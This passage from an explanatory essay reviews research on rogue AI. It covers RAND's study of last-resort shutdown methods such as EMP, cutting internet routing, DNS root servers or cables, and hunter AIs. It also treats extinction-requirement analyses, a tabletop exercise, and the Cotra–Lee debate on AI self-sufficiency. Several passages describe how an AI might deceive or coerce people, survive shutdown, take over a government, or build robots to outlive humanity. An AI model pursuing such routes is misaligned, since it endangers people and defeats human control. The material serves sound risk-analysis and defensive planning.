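Vox's *How to kill a rogue AI* describes Starfish Prime, an American nuclear test above the Pacific in 1962. Its electromagnetic pulse put out some streetlights in Hawaii, around 1,400 km away. The test shows that the effect is real, but it is weak evidence of what a pulse would do to a modern data centre, and nobody can test this directly without causing the damage.

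The pulses would probably hurt people more reliably than they hurt the AI. They could bring down power grids and telephone networks over whole countries, and other nuclear states might mistake the launches for a first strike and retaliate. If the AI had shielded machines or stored copies, it could survive, and people would have crippled the equipment they needed to fight it.

Shutting down the internet would be less violent. The aim is to stop the AI from copying itself and coordinating its copies, and Vermeer describes three ways to attempt it:

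- The largest network operators could stop announcing the routes that tell other networks where to send data. Most of the internet would become unreachable, but the US government would need control of nearly all these operators at the same time, and many are foreign.
- The twelve organisations that run the root servers of the domain name system, the internet's address book, could turn them off. Nine have their headquarters in the United States, and the others are in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan. Other computers keep copies of the entries, so most lookups would go on working for about a day.
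- People could physically disconnect the exchanges where networks meet and the undersea cables between continents. There are more than 1,000 exchanges and 600 active or planned cables. Disabling the 10 to 20 busiest exchanges and key groups of cables might disrupt most traffic, but satellites and private links would remain.

He considers the root servers the easier target, but doubts that losing them would hinder a capable AI, which could store numerical addresses and do without names. This objection is much weaker for an agent that depends on a remote model. Such an agent has to reach the model whatever address it uses, so shutting down routes could cut it off.

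None of the three methods would delete an AI that has its own weights. A copy in a data centre would keep running and could still operate any equipment on the local network. People would have to find and remove it without the internet. Sites that disconnected in 1988 had the same problem, because the emailed repairs could not reach them. A shutdown would also interrupt payments, emergency services, military communications and the industrial control systems that rely on the internet.

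The remaining option is to use other software against the AI. Self-copying programs that Vermeer calls digital vermin could spread to the same computers and use up their processing power, leaving less for the AI. Alternatively, a specialised "hunter/killer" AI could break into infected machines and delete the rogue copies. Both would need to be very good at hacking, and the rogue AI might fix the security flaws they used to get in.

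Tight human control may leave a hunter too restricted to beat an opponent with no restrictions, but giving it enough freedom to win could turn it into a second rogue AI. The hunter would have a considerable advantage in computing power, because its owners could give it whole data centres, while the rogue AI would have to gather computing power from scattered machines and fight their defences to keep it. Vermeer thinks a hunter is more likely to work than the other two options, though it is still highly speculative.

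Welchia, a worm released in August 2003, is a small precedent. It deleted another worm, Blaster, from many computers and tried to install the patch against it, but it also produced so much traffic that it disrupted Air Canada's check-in desks and the US Navy's internal network. This happened even though Welchia's author apparently meant well and Blaster had no means of resisting removal. The German police avoided this problem with Emotet because they sent their uninstaller only to machines that were already contacting police servers. That method would not be possible against an AI that accepted no outside commands.

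Vermeer concludes that existing tools are unlikely to stop an AI that has spread worldwide, so it matters more to prevent the situation and to plan with other countries beforehand. His pessimism is convincing for the case he assumes, but it depends partly on the assumption that one country must act alone and at once. The operations against Conficker, GameOver Zeus and Emotet all relied on cooperation across borders, and two of them on long preparation. Far fewer machines can run a large model than could run Emotet, so if data-centre operators agreed in advance whose warning to trust and which machines to stop, they could do a good deal without anyone shutting down the internet.

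## Scenario studies and forecasts of AI acting without human labour

Vermeer's paper on last resorts assumed an AI that could keep running after its human maintainers were gone. No such AI exists to test, so researchers have worked out what an AI would need to wipe people out, rehearsed an attack with officials, and estimated when AI might do without human labour.

A scenario study starts from an outcome and works back to the conditions it needs. If a condition is missing, the outcome cannot happen by that route, but the study does not estimate how often all the conditions will occur together. An exercise puts people into an invented crisis to see what they ask for and where they disagree. It does not show how likely the crisis is, because the designers chose it. A forecast gives a probability, but forecasters must rely on judgement because there are no past cases of self-sufficient AI to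 count.

Forecasters may also be talking about different outcomes. People in the industry use "p(doom)" for the probability that AI causes a catastrophe, but some mean human extinction and others mean the collapse of civilisation or the loss of control over society, as Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) explains. The AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy has put the probability at 99.99%, while Yann LeCun, who founded AMI Labs, thinks such a catastrophe is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. Different definitions might explain some of that gap, but hardly all of it.

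### What extinction would require

*On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a RAND report by Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon, examines whether an AI with the objective of killing every human could succeed. It does not assess whether an AI would ever have that objective. In *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* in Scientific American, Vermeer writes that they started with the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, numerous and widely scattered, and then tried to disprove it.

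A disease that killed 99.99% of people would be by far the worst event in history, but it could still not meet the study's definition of extinction. More than 800,000 people would remain alive, and Vermeer thinks that a few thousand survivors could eventually revive the species.

They examined three threats and reached a different verdict on each:

- **Nuclear weapons.** They found no plausible way for an AI to cause extinction. A nuclear war would be cataclysmic, but some people would probably survive it.
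- **Pathogens.** They could not determine whether this was a likely extinction risk, and could not rule it out. Communities that isolated themselves would be the main obstacle.
- **Geoengineering**, meaning deliberate large-scale change to the climate. They judged that this could in principle make the earth uninhabitable, which might refute their hypothesis. But they could not see clearly what an AI would contribute to it.

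The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes the report's list of what an AI would need in any of the three cases:

1. the objective of causing extinction;
2. the ability to work through key cyber-physical systems, meaning computers joined to physical equipment;
3. a way to keep itself running once nobody was left to maintain it;
4. enough skill at persuasion or deceit to win people's help while escaping notice.

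Vermeer writes that an AI lacking any of the four capabilities would fail. He calls each scenario "immensely challenging" and says none could happen by accident, but he thinks somebody could plausibly build an AI with all four, perhaps unintentionally.

The third requirement matters most to the dispute about robots. If an AI caused a catastrophe that killed the people it depended on to run power stations and repair data centres, it would stop working, probably while scattered groups of survivors were still alive.

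The list of requirements is more useful than the verdicts, because three analysts can assess only the routes they think of, and failing to find one does not show that none exists. Vermeer and his colleagues also accept that an attacker might combine several methods, and that a much smaller population would be more vulnerable to the next disaster, so their verdict on any single method may be too reassuring. But an attacker using any sudden method would still have to deal with survivors after the economy had stopped.

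### An exercise with an unknown attacker

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports four two-hour runs of an exercise called Robot Insurgency, beginning in spring 2025. Participants played senior officials on the US National Security Council who had to advise the president.

Of the 50 participants, seven were current or former government principals (the most senior officials), ten were current or former government staff, and 33 were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. In one run, only one participant had government experience. The results therefore reflect researchers' views at least as much as those of people who have handled a crisis.

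In the first half, participants learned of a huge cyberattack on driverless vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems. The attack had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and there were reports of similar attacks worldwide. In the second half, set a week later, they learned that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible. The agents had spread around the world and begun taking over factories. They did not communicate, and nobody knew their motives.

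Participants could not settle who was behind the attack in the first half because the designers had withheld the answer, so their difficulty does not show how well real investigators would do. Their preferred responses are more informative, because they depended on the suspect and were incompatible with one another. If China was responsible, participants considered the attack an act of war and wanted to block further Chinese moves, for example around Taiwan. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted China in an international coalition. If a rogue AI was responsible, they would need China's help quickly to lock down networks.

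Some measures made sense regardless of who was responsible, such as protecting critical infrastructure and military communications and isolating data centres that might be compromised. In past cyberattacks, operators likewise restored power and water without knowing who had interrupted them. Governments need to identify the attacker mainly to decide whom to fight and whom to trust.

A small real example came a year later, when OpenAI linked its own agents to the Hugging Face intrusion four days after Hugging Face disclosed it. But OpenAI owned the agents, had records of their actions, and was willing to admit responsibility. A government trying to trace an attack from abroad might have none of these advantages.

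Participants in all four runs also wanted to shut down machines that the agents might control, but did not know which machines these were or whether the government could shut them down. Many companies make and operate such equipment, and some of it is imported. Some participants proposed building physical off switches into the machines, and others worried about security and civil rights. Two groups discussed what to tell the public but did not agree on whether civilians should destroy dangerous machines, because civilians might wreck equipment needed for the recovery.

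Many participants thought an effective response to the rogue agents might be nearly impossible. Their view is little evidence of how far real agents could spread, because the designers had written the scenario so that the agents were already everywhere. RAND has since used the same format in Europe, with senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026, *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*). In those sessions, the scenario involved criminals exploiting a fictional AI model, which is closer to attacks that have already happened.

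### Ten years or fifty

The rogue agents in Robot Insurgency took over factories, but the exercise did not cover whether they could have kept those factories running without human labour. Cotra and Lee debated this question in Asterisk magazine in 2026. Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI is more likely than not within ten years. Lee's median estimate is 50 years, with less than a 10% chance within 20 years and a 10–20% chance that it never happens.

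Cotra sets a demanding standard for self-sufficiency in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence. The AIs would have to repair their power supply and buildings and eventually replace them. They would also have to grow. At first they might improve their software to fit more copies onto the same hardware, but in the end they would have to mine quartz, make silicon wafers, etch chips and build power stations. An AI that kept running for a few years on equipment people had left behind would not qualify.

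The debate also bears on forecasts of human extinction. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, puts the chance of extinction within a decade at over 10%, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). Lee gives a lower probability to self-sufficient AI within 20 years. Both estimates can be right only if some of the extinction risk comes from disasters that the AIs would not survive either, or from other causes.

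#### Hands

Lee thinks today's humanoid robots are far worse than people at handling objects. They can dance, but they struggle to pick something up without crushing it. Brooks, who co-founded the Roomba maker iRobot, argues in *Why Today’s Humanoids Won’t Learn Dexterity* that the huge sums companies are spending on training will not solve this. He points out that a human hand has about 17,000 receptors for light touch (Fortune, 2025).

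Cotra suspects that the robots' software is a bigger problem than their bodies, as she thinks it was for driverless cars. Clara Collier, who moderated the debate, mentioned the related argument that driverless cars use laser and radar sensors to make up for cameras that are worse than eyes, and robots might make up for poor touch in a similar way. Anthropic's robot dog gives Cotra's view some support, since people using a hand controller fetched the ball with the same body that Claude could not control well enough, although fetching a beach ball requires no fingers. Lee accepted that cheap, reliable robots with poor hands might do most jobs if people redesigned machines to have bigger knobs.

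#### Repair

Lee also worries that robots wear out. He contrasts a million-dollar prototype, which runs for an hour or two on a battery and needs repair after a few days, with a human body, which can work for decades and heals its own cuts.

Breakdowns matter more when there are no people to do repairs, as a simple model shows. Suppose a robot works for *L* days between breakdowns, and each repair takes *r* days of robot labour, including the labour of making and delivering the spare part. The robots spend a fraction *r*/*L* of their working time on repairs. If they break down weekly and a repair takes one day, that is a manageable 14%. If a repair takes seven days, repairs take up all their working time, and if it takes longer, the number of working robots shrinks.

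At present *r* looks small because people mine the metal, make the motors and drive the lorries. A robot that is cheap to repair today might not be able to sustain itself if other robots had to do all that work.

#### Scale

Cotra believes that companies already make thousands or tens of thousands of humanoid robots a year. She asked Lee whether it would be right to extrapolate from the growth in production once robots were good enough and output was doubling every year. He agreed that manufacturing costs fall predictably after such a trend begins, but said it is hard to predict when robots will become reliable enough.

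If robot production starts at 10,000 a year and doubles annually, and no robots wear out, the total reaches about 10 million after ten years, passes 100 million in the fourteenth year and passes a billion in the seventeenth. Cotra thinks an AI civilisation of reasonable size would need millions of bodies, which fits her forecast. Lee puts the number at 100 million to a billion, but on these assumptions that adds only four to seven years. The number of robots needed explains little of the gap between forecasts of ten and fifty years. As Cotra pointed out, most of the gap comes from disagreement over whether today's robots count as the start of the trend.

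Lee's strongest evidence for a slow start is Starship's wheeled delivery robot. When he wrote about it six years before the debate, it already worked well and seemed about to appear everywhere. The company has grown a great deal since, but its robots are still not everywhere. Lee suspects that repairs, supervision and thin profits slowed their spread. Cotra can fairly reply that robots for chip factories would attract far more money than delivery robots.

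#### Tacit knowledge

Some of what workers know is not written down. Lee says thousands of people in Taiwan know things such as which settings keep a particular machine from failing. He therefore thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared, leaving the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories.

Cotra answers that companies will already have trained AIs on this knowledge, because automating chip production is profitable, and that more general AIs will be able to work out the rest from textbooks and by trial and error. The profit argument is convincing for chip factories, where demand exceeds supply, but less so for the thousands of obscure suppliers behind them, as Collier objected. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to do those jobs, much as language models learned coding, conversation and essay writing at around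 the same time. Trial and error takes time, and after a sudden loss of all human workers the AIs would have to learn before the power stations failed. They would be much safer if they had practised while people were still there.

#### The last one per cent

Lee expects companies to prefer specialised machines bolted to the floor, with a person to carry parts to them and repair them. Automation might then cover 95–99% of the work, but people would remain essential. Companies would scale up the machines and the people together.

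Cotra makes a similar distinction in a later post on Planned Obsolescence. Tractors and harvesters account for most of a modern farm's yield, but if nobody could do any farm work, output would fall to zero because the machines would sit idle. The same is true of every major industry today. A factory can therefore automate almost every task and still depend on people as much as before, if it cannot skip the remaining ones. Cotra uses "adequacy" to mean the point at which machines could first produce anything at all by themselves. She thinks AI research may be close to that point, but that making the chips and electricity AIs run on is further away.

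### People with cameras and earpieces

Cotra describes a milestone between today's economy and full AI self-sufficiency, in which an AI directs unskilled people through cameras and earpieces. Lee agrees that this will become possible before full self-sufficiency, perhaps a decade or more before, although he hopes that people would not put up with it.

Cotra and Lee disagree about how many people would still be needed. Cotra first suggested a thousand, and later explained that she meant thousands of people working alongside millions of robots, doing odd jobs that the machines could not manage. Lee rejected both figures and thought tens of millions more likely, because people all over the world mine, log, climb telephone poles and crawl under floors to connect cables. A robot might do 99% of such a job, but somebody would still have to be there for the other 1%.

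Simple arithmetic supports his point. Keeping one person on duty at a site day and night takes at least two people, each working twelve hours every day. A thousand people could cover at most 500 sites worldwide, and ten million could cover five million. Travelling crews could serve sites that need only occasional visits, so the number of people needed depends on how many jobs can wait. Unless the robots hardly ever need help, 500 sites seems very few for an economy that includes mines, chip plants, ports and a power grid.

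Cotra guesses that sustaining today's AIs takes tens of millions of people, about as many as Lee expects a much more automated system to need. Neither figure comes from a count, and Cotra would like someone to map the whole supply chain, find out how many people it depends on, and track that number over time.

She cares about how many workers an AI would need because the number determines how it could get them. It might bribe or threaten a few hundred or a few thousand people, or find that many who were willing to betray everyone else. Nobody could secretly recruit ten million, so an AI that needed that many would have to control a government or keep an ordinary economy running.

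Tens of millions of people are already paid to do work that keeps AIs running. Power station workers, for example, supply electricity without asking whether it goes to a hospital or a data centre. As long as society functions, an AI would not need to recruit these people. Its dependence on them would become a weakness only if they refused to work, or if the AI did something that stopped them from working.

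### Causing harm and outliving humanity

*AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech* acknowledges that an AI without robots of its own could destroy itself along with humanity, or rule over people without replacing them. The AI would need infrastructure that works without people only if it is to continue after they are gone, so the title overstates the need for robots.

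The amount of physical independence an AI needs therefore varies greatly with the outcome:

| Outcome | Work that people could still do for the AI | Work it would have to manage without them |
|---|---|---|
| A deadly attack using other people's machines | Building, powering and repairing all of them | None |
| Lasting control over living people | Nearly all physical labour | None, while people keep working |
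| Extinction, after which the AI also stops | Everything until society collapses | Whatever it takes to reach the last survivors |
| Extinction, after which the AI continues | Everything until society collapses | Maintaining and expanding an industrial economy |

Cotra expects self-sufficient AI much sooner than Lee does, but she also thinks AIs might take over the world and keep control while still relying on people for important physical work. If so, it would be a mistake to wait for self-sufficiency before taking precautions. An AI in control of a government could also kill people gradually over decades, without causing the sudden collapse that makes human maintainers so important in RAND's analysis.

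The scenario in the top row needs the least new technology. *Averting a Robot Catastrophe* (Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues, 2025) warns that a single software update might put millions of robots owned by other people under an attacker's control. That count includes driverless cars and drones, most of which could never maintain a power station. But a hijacked car can still injure people and block roads, and its owner will have charged and serviced it. The paper recommends designing robots for specialised jobs, which limits what an attacker could do with each one. This would also make the robots worse at sustaining themselves.

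Lee's median forecast is that an AI could do without people in fifty years. But an AI could kill a great many people without ever reaching that point, so his median is not a forecast of when AI will become dangerous.

### Whether an AI could become independent later

Those who think an AI could have broad physical effects can reply that it could start by acting through people rather than robots, use them to build robots or develop new biological technology, and later stop depending on them. This reasoning is sound, because an AI that needs people now will not necessarily always need them. Cotra accepts that AIs might manipulate or coerce people into providing what they need.

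How difficult it would be for an AI to do without human labour depends on whether people understand what they are building. *AI-kills-everyone scenarios* estimates that an AI which had taken over a country might need around a year to build its robotic infrastructure, but gives no calculation to support this. The post also expects the infrastructure to become comparable in size to the world economy, and says that hiding it could be difficult. Throughout that time, the AI would depend on its workers not walking out and on foreign governments not attacking.

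The reply is more convincing if the AI does not have to act in secret. Cotra expects AI companies, chip factories and equipment makers to automate themselves as fast as they can, because it will make them faster and cheaper. An AI could then become independent of people by doing the work its owners bought it for, and would not have to deceive anyone until the end. The difficulties Lee sees with hands and repair would still affect how long this took.

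Open construction would at least be visible. Lee would track how many humanoid robots companies make, what they cost and how easily they can be repaired. Cotra would also track the quality of the robots' hands and the share of chip and power production that still needs people. Governments could respond by requiring people to do some essential task, although firms that complied would lose money to those that did not. It might also be unclear for a long time whether the few remaining workers could be replaced. Cotra expects some ambiguity of this kind, and companies would have little reason to dismiss those workers to find out.

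New biological technology would avoid the need for millions of humanoid robots. Cotra imagines very intelligent AIs directing people and machines in laboratories to make tiny, partly biological devices that copy themselves. She thinks a very low probability for this is hard to justify. Lee concedes that clever enough AIs would probably find something, but he thinks it might take decades and a different kind of technology. Nobody has built such devices, so there is little evidence for either view.

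An AI with self-copying devices would still depend on people unless the devices could also run the AI or make the chips it runs on. If it still ran in ordinary data centres, it would need a person or a machine to replace a failed electrical transformer.
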